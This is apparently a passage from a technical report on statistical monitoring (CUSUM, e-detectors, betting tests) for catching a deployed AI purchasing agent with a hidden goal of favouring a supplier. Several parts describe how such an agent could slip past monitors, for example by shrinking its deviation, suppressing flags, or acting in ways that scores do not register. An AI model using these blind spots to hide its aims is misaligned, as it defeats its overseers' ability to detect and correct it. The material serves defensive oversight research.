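Lorden's formula is still correct as a limit, because it keeps the part of the delay that grows with the false-alarm interval and drops a part that doesn't. For the slight change, the dropped part is about 7 nats, more than half of the 11.51. Even at one false alarm per billion orders, the formula gives a delay of about 9,400 orders, while the finer approximation gives 6,100. At one per thousand, the formula gives 3,100 orders, which can't be right, because a monitor that ignored the orders and raised alarms at random, once per thousand on average, would have a delay of only 1,000.

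The formula does predict fairly accurately how much reducing false alarms delays detection. Making the interval between false alarms ten times longer adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the evidence required. This delays detection by roughly 1,000 orders for the slight change and 27 for the blatant one.

The same caution applies to published figures. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* uses Lorden's formula to calculate that no detector could catch the start of a hallucination in less than about 1.3 tokens on average. But it assumes a false alarm every 100 tokens, which is too short an interval for the formula to be exact, so 1.3 is better read as a rough guide than as a strict minimum. Ramtin and colleagues prove that the formula also fails when the deviation shrinks as the interval grows, and an agent that knew the interval might shrink its deviation in this way. In the cases they study,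 approximations based on the threshold and the KL divergence become exact.

The figures of 1,900 and 90 orders are approximations too, because they ignore overshoot. A company that wanted a precise interval would set its threshold by simulating a faithful agent.

### Which kind of false alarm to limit

CUSUM's false alarms arrive more or less at random, so even if they are 100,000 orders apart on average, there is about a 10% chance of one in the first 10,000 orders and a 63% chance in the first 100,000. If the monitor runs for ever, a false alarm is certain. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) discusses the average interval alongside two stricter criteria. The company could limit the probability of a false alarm within a fixed period, or the probability of ever having one.

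Limiting the probability of a false alarm within a fixed period is a moderately stricter requirement, and *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) derives CUSUM thresholds for it. If the company wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in 100,000 orders, the average interval between false alarms must be about 1.95 million orders. The delay in detecting the slight change then rises from 1,900 orders to about 3,300.

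When a monitor has to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, late changes take much longer to detect. One method starts a new test at every order and gives each test a share of the total false-alarm probability. The shares can total at most 5%, so later tests must get smaller shares. If the test that starts at order s gets a share of 0.05/(s(s + 1)), detecting a change after 1,000 orders takes 16.8 nats of evidence, or about 7,600 orders from the slightly diverged agent. Detecting a change after a million orders takes 30.6 nats, or about 13,800 orders.

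| Requirement | Delay for the slight change |
|---|---|
| One false alarm per 100,000 orders on average | 1,900 |
| At most a 5% chance within 100,000 orders | 3,300 |
| At most a 5% chance ever, change after 1,000 orders | 7,600 |
| At most a 5% chance ever, change after 1,000,000 orders | 13,800 |

Other ways of dividing the 5% give different numbers, but the delay still grows with the age of the deployment. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) bounds the delay of its own algorithm under both approaches. The bound grows with ln γ when the algorithm controls the average interval, and with ln(Δ/α) when it controls the probability of any false alarm, where Δ is the number of observations before the change and α is the permitted probability. Under the stricter guarantee, the average delay can be infinite, because a detector can have some chance of never reacting to a change. *Non-partitioned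 e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) therefore states its delays under that guarantee as bounds that hold with high probability.

Critics of the average interval say it can hide a large group of early false alarms. For example, the company might run many faithful agents, and the checker might misjudge one in ten of them, perhaps because they buy unusual goods. If those agents set off an alarm after 100 orders on average and the rest after 10 million, the average interval is about 9 million orders, even though a tenth of the faithful agents come under suspicion almost at once. In theory, the average interval can even be infinite for a monitor that detects changes in finite time, when the reference behaviour is a mixture of several possible distributions. Some statisticians have proposed limiting the probability of a false alarm within any stretch of a given length,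 which would expose the early alarms in this example.

The average interval between false alarms makes most sense as a criterion when the company investigates each false alarm and then restarts the monitor. *On Robustness of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2015) analyses this setting. The probability of any false alarm is a better criterion if one alarm would permanently shut down something important. For a purchasing agent, a false alarm takes somebody an afternoon to check against the order book, so it is hard to justify waiting thousands more orders to detect a change under the second criterion.

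Whichever criterion the company picks, it has to specify the unit it applies to, such as a token or a whole text. The texts in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* have about 120 tokens each, so a monitor that may raise a false alarm in only 1% of texts has to keep its false alarm rate per token near 1 in 10,000, which is about a hundred times stricter than a limit of 1% per token.

Checking the interval between false alarms on real records is also difficult, because most records are shorter than the interval. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (Miyagawa and Ebihara, 2026) shows that the usual estimate is too low because it leaves out every record that ended without an alarm. Suppose the company has 100 faithful records of 1,000 orders each and the true interval is 100,000 orders. It should expect about one false alarm, and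 if that alarm came at order 500 of its record, the usual estimate would be 500. The paper uses a method from medical statistics that treats records without an alarm like patients who were still alive when the study ended. This reduces the error, but the estimate can't exceed the length of the longest record, so here it would be at most 1,000. To get an estimate near 100,000, the company has to assume that false alarms occur at a constant rate and divide the total number of orders by the number of alarms.

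### When the goal drifts instead of switching

The theory so far assumes that the flag rate jumps from 2% to 3% on a particular order. An agent's behaviour might instead shift gradually, as it builds up notes from earlier tasks or as sellers learn how to influence it. If the flag rate climbs steadily from 2% to 3% over 10,000 orders, the early orders provide almost no evidence of the change because the rate is still close to 2%.

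A CUSUM designed for a 3% rate is especially poor at detecting the early part of such a drift. While the flag rate is below 2.47%, each order lowers the total on average. The drifting agent doesn't pass 2.47% until about 4,700 orders after the drift began, by which time the same monitor would usually have caught an abrupt change. A chance cluster of flags can set off an alarm earlier, but on average the delay is thousands of orders longer than for an abrupt change. However, a slow drift does less damage at first, because an agent with a flag rate of 2.2% is diverting few orders.

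Drift also makes the choice of reference more important. Comparing each block of 1,000 orders with the block before lets the monitor keep up with new prices and products, but it can hide gradual drift. In this example, the underlying flag rates of neighbouring blocks differ by only 0.1 percentage points, while chance alone makes the observed rates differ by about 0.7 points. No comparison would look unusual during a move from 2% to 3%. A moving reference can also miss an abrupt change. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* warns that once the reference and the current window both contain only data from after the change, the difference between them is zero, and a detector that has kept no earlier evidence may miss the change altogether.

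A fixed reference from a period when the company trusted the agent avoids this problem, because the evidence keeps growing for as long as the agent stays away from its old behaviour. But the monitor will also react to a new office or a new product range. The company could wait to update the reference until somebody has checked that the agent's recent orders were sound.

### Alarms for deployed language models

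In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Yao Xie (2026) argues that monitoring and change-point detection should become "central tools" for deployed language models. Xie observes that a model can pass every test before release and still behave differently later, because its users change, its developer updates it, the documents it retrieves change, and people find new ways to attack it. The operator then needs to know whether the system's behaviour has changed, rather than whether one answer is good.

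Xie proposes reducing each completed interaction to a score, learning how the score behaves in a reference period, and running an alarm rule such as CUSUM on the stream of scores. The score might measure how often the model makes things up or refuses requests, or how often users correct it. After an alarm, the operator could start an audit or human review, recalibrate the system, or suspend one feature.

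The argument comes from a short discussion article with no experiment, so it offers no evidence about how long such alarms would take. The article argues persuasively that the operator of a long-running system needs a rule for repeated checking, and CUSUM takes little enough computation to run on every interaction. Finding a suitable score is harder. Xie warns that interactions depend on one another and that behaviour may keep moving after a change, and either would break the assumptions behind the figure of 1,900 orders. If the goal is hidden, the operator also has to choose a score that the goal affects, usually without knowing what the goal is.

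## What if the monitor does not know what the hidden goal is?

CUSUM needed about 1,900 orders to catch the slight change and 90 to catch the blatant one, but only because the company knew the diverged flag rate in advance. A company can estimate the faithful rate from orders it trusts, but it will rarely have a sample of orders from an agent with the hidden goal, because it doesn't know what that goal is.

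Guessing too high a diverged rate delays the alarm much more than guessing too low. If the company designs CUSUM for a 3% rate and the agent is blatant, each order adds 0.031 nats instead of 0.084, and the alarm comes after about 165 orders instead of 90. If the company designs it for 10% and the agent diverges only slightly, each order lowers the total by 0.034 nats on average. The alarm then comes only after a chance cluster of flags, which takes about 7,300 orders instead of 1,900. Designing for the smallest divergence that matters is therefore safer, but some methods do better than a single guess.

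### Letting the record choose the rate

The generalised likelihood ratio replaces the unknown diverged rate with the rate that best fits the record. If the checker flags 30 of 1,000 orders, the best-fitting rate is 3% and the evidence is 2.2 nats. If it flags 100, the best-fitting rate is 10% and the evidence is 84 nats.

Choosing the rate in hindsight exaggerates the evidence. For example, the checker has a 2% chance of flagging a faithful agent's first order. If it does, the best-fitting rate is 100%, and the ratio is 1/0.02 = 50. If it doesn't, the best-fitting rate is zero, and the ratio is 1/0.98. The average ratio is 0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1/0.98 = 2. An ordinary likelihood ratio averages 1 when the agent is faithful, and the SPRT's limit on false alarms depends on that. A generalised ratio therefore needs a higher threshold.

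Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (*E-detectors*, 2023) note that the theory behind such thresholds mostly covers the limit in which false alarms become very rare, and that the computation grows with the length of the record. An operator can cap the computation by using only a recent window of the record, but the best window length depends on the size of the change, which is unknown. A window of 500 orders would hold only 1.1 nats of evidence, on average, against the slightly diverged agent.

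### Betting against the reference behaviour

Suppose the company starts with £1 and can bet before each order on whether the checker will flag it. The odds are 49 to 1 against a flag, which are fair if the agent is faithful. If the company expects 3% of orders to be flagged, it should stake 1/98 of its money on a flag each time. A flag then multiplies its money by 1 + 49/98 = 1.5, and an unflagged order multiplies it by 97/98. These are the SPRT's likelihood ratios for single orders, so the company's money in pounds equals the likelihood ratio for all the orders so far.

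The company can also change its stake from order to order, as long as it bases each stake only on earlier orders. For instance, it can estimate the flag rate from those orders and bet as if the estimate were correct. This keeps the main advantage of the generalised ratio without using hindsight. If the agent is faithful, the company cannot make money on average, however it bets. Its money is an e-process, which is a running quantity that never goes below zero and whose average is at most 1 under the reference behaviour, whatever rule decides when to stop and look at it.

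Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, extends the SPRT's limit on false alarms to every e-process. Let E be the e-process, and raise an alarm when it first reaches 1/α. Stop at the alarm or after N orders, whichever comes first. Then

1 ≥ average of E at the stop ≥ (1/α) × P(alarm within N orders).

The first step follows from the definition of an e-process. The second holds because E is at least 1/α if there was an alarm and at least zero otherwise. The probability of a false alarm within N orders is therefore at most α. Since this is true for every N, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is also at most α.

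The proof still works if the bets are worse than fair for the company. Suppose a faithful agent's flag rate varies but never exceeds 2%. On an order with a 1.5% chance of a flag, the 3% bet multiplies the company's money by 0.015 × 1.5 + 0.985 × 97/98 = 0.997 on average, so the false-alarm limit still holds. The orders can also depend on each other, as long as the chance of a flag on the next order is at most 2% given everything that has happened so far. This condition is much weaker than what the SPRT's optimality theorem requires, but a monitor built this way will not detect a rise in the flag rate from 1.5% to 2%.

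Shin and colleagues demonstrated the approach on eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that no game's points difference exceeded 80 and that the average was at most −1 before any improvement. Their monitor, set to guarantee at least 1,000 games between false alarms, detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

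### What a mixture costs

Another way to handle an unknown rate is to divide the initial £1 among several bettors, each of whom assumes a different rate. The total is a mixture of likelihood ratios, which is still an e-process because an average of fair games is fair. If the bettor with the right rate started with a share w, the total is always at least w times what that bettor would have had with the whole pound. The mixture therefore needs at most ln(1/w) extra nats of evidence.

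Suppose a test may have at most a 0.1% chance of ever accusing a faithful agent. It then raises the alarm at £1,000, or 6.9 nats. The test has no lower threshold at which it clears the agent, and the figures ignore any overshoot past the alarm threshold.

| How the company bets | Extra evidence, in nats | Orders at a 3% rate | Orders at a 10% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the true rate | 0 | 3,120 | 82 |
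| Half on 3%, half on 10% | 0.7 | 3,430 | 90 |
| A tenth on each of ten rates, one of them true | at most 2.3 | 4,160 | 109 |
| Evenly over all rates from 0% to 100% | 4.6 (at 3%), 2.1 (at 10%) | 5,200 | 107 |

A monitor that does not know which of the two rates applies needs only about 10% more orders. Even complete ignorance raises the number by two thirds in the slight case and less than a third in the blatant one. The even spread does relatively badly at 3% because it puts most of the money on rates far above any plausible one. By contrast, halving the deviation nearly quadrupled the sample. Not knowing the size of a shift in the flag rate is therefore a fairly minor problem compared with the shift being small.

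A mixture can also include rates below 2%. An agent that avoids anything unusual to escape notice might have a flag rate of 1%. A monitor that bets only on increases would treat the low rate as evidence that the agent is faithful. A bet on 1% would gain 0.0031 nats per order, which is more than the monitor can gain from the slightly diverged agent.

### A guaranteed interval between false alarms

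To detect a change partway through the deployment, the company needs bets that begin at different times. Shin and colleagues start a new e-process at every observation and call the sum of these processes an e-detector. In betting terms, the company puts in a new £1 before each order and raises an alarm when its total holdings reach, say, £100,000.

The guarantee on false alarms has a one-line proof. If the agent is faithful, the company's average holdings when it stops are at most the average amount it has put in, at £1 per order. It holds at least £100,000 at the alarm, so the average number of orders before a false alarm is at least 100,000. Unlike a precisely tuned CUSUM threshold, the £100,000 threshold can be set without simulating a faithful agent.

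If every bet is on the same rate, the rule for updating the total is the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion. The authors also define a version that keeps only the largest of the e-processes, as CUSUM does. They recommend the total when the reference behaviour is too uncertain to simulate, because at the same threshold it never raises the alarm later than the other version. For the slight change, an approximation for small steps gives a delay of about 2,100 orders when the company bets only on 3%, and about 2,400 when it puts half its money on 10%.

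Shin and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the delay for a mixture that covers a whole range of rates. Let D_L and D_U be the KL divergences at the bottom and top of the range, and let γ be the required false-alarm interval. The main part of the limit is the evidence

η × [ln γ + ln(1 + log_η(D_U/D_L))],

divided by the KL divergence at the true rate. The inner logarithm, to base η, is rounded up to a whole number, and the company uses whichever η above 1 gives the smallest result. For a range from 3% to 10% and an interval of 100,000 orders, the required evidence rises from 11.5 nats to 16.6. With the smaller terms included, the limit for an agent near 3% is about 8,500 orders, compared with 6,200 if the company knows the rate. Both limits are far above the likely delay, because the proof follows only the bet that started right after the change and ignores the help from all the others.

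### Early false alarms and an unknown reference

*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that e-detectors avoid the early clusters of false alarms that can occur even when the average interval between false alarms is long. If the threshold is b, the probability of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t/b. With a threshold of 100,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 orders is at most 1%. A similar limit applies when the length of the period depends on the data, and Ramdas proves that every alarm rule satisfying this stronger condition is an e-detector with a threshold.

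Some rules meet only the requirement on the average interval before a false alarm. Suppose a monitor flips a coin, raises a false alarm at observation 1 if it lands heads, and waits until observation 7 if it lands tails. Its average interval is 4, but half of its runs begin with a false alarm. Ramdas represents such rules with "weak" e-detectors, but averaging two of these can break the guarantee. Suppose a second monitor uses the same coin with heads and tails reversed. A threshold of 2 should give an average interval of at least 2, but the average of the two monitors' statistics reaches 2 at the first observation every time. A company that needs mixtures because it doesn't know the hidden goal should therefore use ordinary e-detectors.

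The stronger guarantee limits how aggressively a monitor can look for a change at the start. Ramdas gives an example in which a noisy signal rises by one standard deviation and the average false-alarm interval is 100 observations. An ordinary e-detector has at most a 9% chance of catching the change on the first observation. A rule that accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm on that observation catches the change 39% of the time, but its worst-case average delay is 11.5 observations instead of 10.8. That tradeoff might be reasonable just after a model update, when a change is most likely.

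All of these monitors still need some description of faithful behaviour. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* removes that requirement. In the purchasing example, the company would run a separate e-detector against every possible constant flag rate and raise an alarm only when the smallest total reached the threshold, which means that no constant rate explains the record well. A faithful agent with any constant flag rate rarely causes an alarm, because the smallest total can't exceed the total for the agent's true rate.

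If the change comes after a long faithful period, the delay is approximately ln γ / D, the same as if the company had known both rates. The faithful period has to be long because the monitor learns the reference from it. After 1,000 orders, an estimate of a 2% rate has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, nearly half the rise the company wants to detect. If the agent has favoured the supplier since its first order, a constant rate of 3% fits the whole record, so the monitor has no change to detect. The basic method also assumes that a faithful agent's orders all follow the same distribution, so opening a new office could trigger a false alarm.

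### Auditing a model after an update

Richter and colleagues applied betting to language models in 2024, in what they believe was the first use of sequential testing to detect shifts in a model's behaviour. In their test, which compares an original model with a current one, a small neural network trained only on earlier batches of prompts looks for differences between the two models' behaviour scores. If φ is the network's output, the test multiplies its money by

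1 + φ(original's score) − φ(current model's score).

When the scores have the same distribution, the two outputs cancel on average, so the bet is fair. Nobody has to specify in advance how the scores will change, because the network learns this during the test.

The main experiment used three models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. The researchers fine-tuned them on unsafe answers, saved ten versions of each along the way, and measured how toxic their continuations of text prompts were. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 samples, and needed fewer samples for more altered versions. When the researchers compared translation ability instead, the test distinguished Llama 3 from Aya-23-8B, a much better translator, in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples.

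When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the betting test's false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. They also repeated a conventional test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, after every batch, and its rate reached 8.3% for two of the three models. This result agrees with the theory but is weak evidence by itself, because each model had only 24 runs. A rate of 8.3% means two false alarms, and the betting test had one for Llama 3.

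The tolerance setting can keep the test from detecting small shifts. To ignore differences up to a size ε, the test divides its money by e^ε after every prompt, so the money grows only if the evidence exceeds ε nats per prompt. Richter and colleagues set ε to 0.0038 in one experiment, roughly the difference that changing only the sampling settings produced in Llama 3. The test still detected all five versions of the model that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. But the slightly diverged purchasing agent supplies only 0.0022 nats per order, so with the same tolerance the test's money would shrink over time.

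### Wrapping a score in a test

A company may already have a model that scores its agent's work step by step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns such scores into a sequential test of whether a trajectory will end in a wrong answer. The method needs past trajectories labelled as successes or failures, which it splits at random into two halves. On the first half, it trains a simple classifier for each step to predict failure from the scores so far, and converts the prediction into an estimated likelihood ratio. It then sets the alarm threshold using the highest ratio that each successful trajectory in the second half reached.

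The second half is needed because an estimated ratio isn't exactly a fair bet. When the researchers instead used a threshold based on a variant of Ville's inequality, false alarms exceeded the chosen limit on four of the six datasets.

Setting the threshold takes a minimum number of successful trajectories. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the threshold must be above the level that only a share α of successful trajectories exceed. The highest threshold that the data can justify is the largest maximum among n successful trajectories. The chance that all n fall below the required level is (1 − α)ⁿ, and this has to be no more than the acceptable risk δ of setting the threshold too low. So

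n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

To keep the false-alarm rate to 1% with 95% confidence, the method needs at least 299 clean trajectories (n ≥ ln 0.05/ln 0.99 = 298.1). Only successes in the second half of the labelled trajectories count, so the method would need about 1,050 labelled trajectories from an agent that succeeds 57% of the time. With fewer than 299 successes in that half, it sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm.

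A 1% false alarm rate per trajectory is also far too high for a long deployment. If each order is one trajectory, the monitor will raise a false alarm about once every 100 orders. Reducing that to one per 100,000 by the same method would take about 300,000 clean orders.

Sadhuka and colleagues tried E-valuator on three sets of mathematics problems and three sets of general or medical questions. The agents were two tool-using systems, Aviary and OctoTools, and the model Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. E-valuator kept false alarms below the chosen limit on all six datasets. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, a limit of 40% gave these results:

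| Method | Successful trajectories flagged | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score with a cutoff | 60% | 84% |
| Raw score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

It also stopped failing trajectories fairly quickly. On the MATH dataset, with a limit of 30%, it took 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8.

False-alarm limits of 30% or 40% make sense for saving computation, where a false alarm only wastes a good attempt, but they would be useless for accusing an agent of having a hidden goal. Part of the problem was that the scoring models were weak. Given one successful and one failed trajectory, they would score the successful one higher only 59% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset. A better scorer should catch more failures at the same false-alarm rate.

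### Shifts that the score does not register

Neither method can find a change that doesn't alter the distribution of scores. Sadhuka and colleagues note in a footnote that if successful and failed trajectories produce the same distribution of scores, no test based on the scores can beat guessing. Richter and colleagues warn that their test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a rare trigger activates, and that measuring deception is still an open problem.

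Suppose several suppliers often make equally good offers, and the share of orders going to the purchasing agent's favourite rises from 20% to 30%. Every purchase is easy to justify, so the checker still flags 2% of orders, and the flags provide no evidence of the change. But if the company records which supplier wins each order, the favourite's share provides 0.028 nats of evidence per order, about 13 times as much as a rise in the flag rate from 2% to 3% would.

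E-valuator has a further weakness because it learns from labelled failures. An agent with a hidden goal may do its assigned task well while also serving the other goal. Its trajectories would then score as highly as successful work, and the likelihood ratio would fall, making the agent look better than average. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest detecting harmful trajectories as a future use of the method, but that would need examples of harm that resemble what the agent does.

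A monitor that doesn't know the hidden goal can bet on several scores at once. An average of e-processes is still an e-process, even when the scores are related, so a company could watch twenty scores and need at most ln 20, or about 3 nats, of extra evidence. With a 0.1% false-alarm limit, it would catch this favouritism after about 350 orders if someone had thought to include the favourite supplier's share among the twenty scores and one of the bets was on a rise to 30%.

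## Which kinds of noise slow detection, and by how much?

Only some of the noise in the purchasing agent's orders slows a monitor down, and which noise does so depends largely on what the monitor records. In the example below, a monitor that records which supplier the agent chose needs about a hundredth as many orders to detect a hidden goal as one that records only what the agent paid.

### Environmental noise cancels when the monitor sees the choices

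Think of an order as a series of states and actions. The state sₜ is everything in front of the agent at step t, such as the request, the offers and its own notes, and the action aₜ is what it does next. The probability of the whole trajectory is then a product:

P(trajectory) = P(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁, a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × P(s₃|s₂, a₂) × …

The π terms are the agent's choices and the P terms are the environment's responses. A hidden goal changes the π terms. It doesn't change the P terms, because a catalogue returns the same results for the same search whatever the agent is after. When the monitor divides the trajectory's probability under divergence by its probability under faithful behaviour, the P terms cancel:

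likelihood ratio = [π′(a₁|s₁)/π(a₁|s₁)] × [π′(a₂|s₂)/π(a₂|s₂)] × …

where π′ describes the diverged agent and π the faithful one. A freak price may send the agent down an unusual path, but the price is equally improbable under both hypotheses, so it is not evidence for either.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, build an e-process from this likelihood ratio. They prove that the average detection time is at most (ln b + C)/D, where b is the alarm threshold, C is the largest amount by which one action can change the log likelihood ratio, and D is the KL divergence of the agent's choices, averaged over the states that the diverged agent visits. The environment affects the delay only through how often the agent reaches states where its choices reveal the divergence. In a simulated football game with a partly unreliable defender,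 they made an attacker slightly too timid and found that detection time scaled with the inverse square of the deviation, as the theory predicts.

The P terms do not always cancel. If a supplier knew about the favouritism and began to answer the agent differently, the P terms would differ too and would provide evidence. If the agent reads notes that the log leaves out, the monitor has to average over what they might have contained, and this adds back some of the noise. The monitor also needs the faithful probabilities π, which Gauthier and colleagues assume it knows. A company would probably have to estimate them by running a trusted agent many times from the same state.

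### Watching prices instead of choices

Many monitors see only outcomes, or only part of the record. The data-processing inequality says that this can't help. As *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) puts it, transforming data can only reduce the ability to distinguish two distributions. If T is any procedure that turns the full record into something else, such as a summary, a score or a total cost, then

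D(T(record)) ≤ D(record),

where each D compares the diverged agent with the faithful one.

Suppose that on some orders the agent has two nearly tied offers. The favoured supplier charges 2% more but delivers sooner. A faithful agent picks it 50% of the time and a diverged agent 60%. Each choice supplies

0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.0201 nats.

Now suppose the monitor sees only the price paid, and prices vary from order to order with a standard deviation of 10%. The diverged agent pays 2% extra on an additional tenth of these orders, which raises the average price by 0.2%. For a small shift in the average of a roughly normal quantity, the KL divergence is half the square of the shift measured in standard deviations:

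½ × (0.2/10)² = 0.0002 nats.

In near-tied orders, the prices provide about a hundredth as much evidence as the choices. An SPRT with the earlier error rates would need about 316 of these orders if it used the choices and about 31,800 if it used the prices. If only one order in five is nearly tied and the others provide no evidence, the test on choices would need about 1,600 orders in all.

A partial record falls between these cases. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) proves a stronger version of the inequality. If a fixed share of the record is uninformative, the evidence falls by at least that share. It can fall by more, for example when a log contains errors that look like real entries.

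| What the monitor sees | Evidence per near-tied order, in nats | Average orders to a verdict, diverged agent |
|---|---|---|
| Every choice | 0.0201 | 316 |
| Choices, with 30% of them blank | 0.0141 | 450 |
| Choices, with 30% of them replaced by coin flips | 0.0098 | 650 |
| Price relative to a benchmark that leaves 1% unexplained | 0.011 | 580 |
| Price alone | 0.0002 | 31,800 |

The blanks remove exactly 30% of the evidence. The coin flips remove about half, because the monitor can't tell which entries to ignore. The benchmark row shows that a company with only invoices can still use prices to recover more than half of the evidence that the choices would have supplied, if it can predict what an order should cost to within 1%.

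### How random the agent is

The agent's own randomness does not cancel, because it is part of the π terms. A common model of random choice is Boltzmann's rule, under which the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's value under the agent's goal and T measures the randomness. If one action's value is higher than another's by T, the agent is e (about 2.7) times as likely to pick it.

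Let the hidden goal add b to the value of the favoured supplier's offer, and let p be the probability that a faithful agent would choose that offer. For a small b, the evidence per choice is approximately

D ≈ p(1 − p)b²/(2T²).

The effect of b depends on its size relative to T. A rise from 50% to 60% corresponds to b = 0.405T, for which the formula gives 0.0205 nats, close to the exact 0.0201. With more than two options, p(1 − p)b² becomes the variance of the added value across the faithful agent's choices. A goal that raised the value of every option equally would not change behaviour.

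The exact figures below are for an agent that treats its favourite's offer as 1% better than it is. Both T and the gap between the offers are percentages of the price.

| Randomness T | Evidence when the offers are tied, in nats | Evidence when the favourite's offer is 2% worse, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0050 | 0.0049 |
| 2.5% | 0.0196 | 0.0186 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.083 |
| 0.1% | 0.69 | 0.0004 |

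Less random agents are easier to catch only if some of their decisions are close. When the offers are tied, halving the randomness T roughly quadruples the evidence until T is about as small as the bias. A nearly deterministic agent can be detected within a few tied orders because it picks its favourite almost every time. But if the favourite's offer is 2% worse, a 1% bias is too small to make up the difference. An agent with very little randomness then makes the same choice with or without the hidden goal, while a more random agent's choices still occasionally reflect the bias.

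### Orders that are not independent

The earlier sample sizes assumed independent orders. Suppose instead that the agent handles orders in sessions of 20 and carries its notes from one order to the next, so that an odd judgement early in a session affects the rest. If m orders share a session and ρ is the correlation between the flags of any two of them, n orders are worth only

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

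independent ones. Statisticians call this the effective sample size. With m = 20 and a correlation of just 0.1, the divisor is 2.9. The 5,100 orders of the fixed-sample test are then worth about 1,760, and the company needs about 14,800 to get the error rates it wanted. If it doesn't notice the correlation and stops at 5,100, its false-alarm rate is about 3.5% instead of 0.1%.

Researchers who test language models make the same mistake when they count repeated answers to one question as separate evidence. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, avoids this by resampling whole groups of related answers when it calculates uncertainty, as does Kaplan (2026) in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Two of Kaplan's three sets of test questions contain 30 questions in six paraphrases each. If answers to paraphrases of the same question had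 a correlation of 0.5, the 180 answers in each set would be worth about 51 independent ones. For a fixed budget, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend running more tasks with fewer repeats of each, until the tasks run out.

Running totals are also vulnerable when flags come in clusters, because a cluster looks like a change. Mousavi and Reynolds (2008), in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, show that a CUSUM designed for independent yes-or-no observations is not robust when each observation depends on the one before. Suppose a faithful agent's overall flag rate is still 2%, but the chance of a flag immediately after another flag is 20%. By an approximation like the one used earlier for CUSUM, the monitor for blatant divergence would raise false alarms more than ten times as often. The betting methods' guarantee would also fail, because it allows only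 a 2% chance of a flag.

A monitor can account for correlated noise by predicting each observation from the previous ones and testing the prediction errors. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, analyse a signal in which each value equals λ times the previous value, plus a constant and fresh noise. If λ is known and only the constant changes, subtracting λ times the previous value turns the problem into the standard independent one, and they call the correlation "completely irrelevant". The correlation doesn't change the method, but it still affects how long it takes to detect a shift of a given size in the signal's long-run average. Their model implies that each observation provides (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) times as much evidence as it would in independent data with the same variance. With λ = 0.5, detection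 takes about three times as long.

### Easy orders and hard orders

Uneven difficulty slows detection less if the monitor can separate the hard orders from the easy ones. In the earlier mix, three quarters of the orders are stationery, with a 1% flag rate, and one quarter are furniture, with a 5% rate. If divergence adds one percentage point to each rate, a monitor that pools all the orders sees a rise from 2% to 3% and gets 0.0022 nats of evidence per order. If it keeps the two types apart, a flagged stationery order adds ln(2/1) = 0.69 to the total, while a flagged furniture order adds only ln(6/5) = 0.18. The average evidence rises to 0.0032 nats per order, and the SPRT needs about 2,000 orders instead of 2,873.

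Hospitals already monitor surgeons in this way. A standard CUSUM may react to a change in the mix of patients even when surgical performance has stayed the same, according to *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine*, which credits Steiner and colleagues with a version that adjusts for each patient's preoperative risk. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on cardiac surgery data and found that even with this adjustment, the patient mix considerably affected false alarms, which became rarer as the average risk score rose. A company that adjusts for order type should therefore recalculate its alarm threshold when the mix changes.

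Agent developers comparing configurations can make a simpler correction. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) subtracts each task's average score before pooling results across tasks, which keeps differences in task difficulty from being mistaken for differences between agents.

### Harmless changes that look like divergence

Collecting more data does not average out the effect of a change in the agent's users, tools or model version.

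Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on the same coding tasks under six settings, from tight limits on computing resources to none. Under the tightest limits, the system killed a task whenever it briefly used too much memory, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With no limits, 0.5% did, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher. Fewer crashes explain only part of that gain, because some approaches also need plenty of memory to work. For example, some models begin a statistics task by installing a large set of software packages. A monitor that tracks success rates could therefore mistake the effect of a tighter memory limit for a drop in the agent's effort.

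The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where scores rose by 1.54 points when the agent had five times as much memory. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, but did not measure this. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, the benchmark behind the 6-point result, have since used Anthropic's method to choose resource settings that don't affect the scores, and version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

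A monitor can tolerate harmless changes up to a certain size, but this makes detection much slower. Suppose such changes could move the faithful agent's flag rate anywhere up to 2.5%. The company would then have to distinguish 3% from 2.5% rather than from 2%, which cuts the evidence to 0.00048 nats per order and lengthens the average test from 2,873 orders to about 13,200. If harmless changes could move the rate to 3%, no number of flags would be enough to detect the slightly diverged agent.

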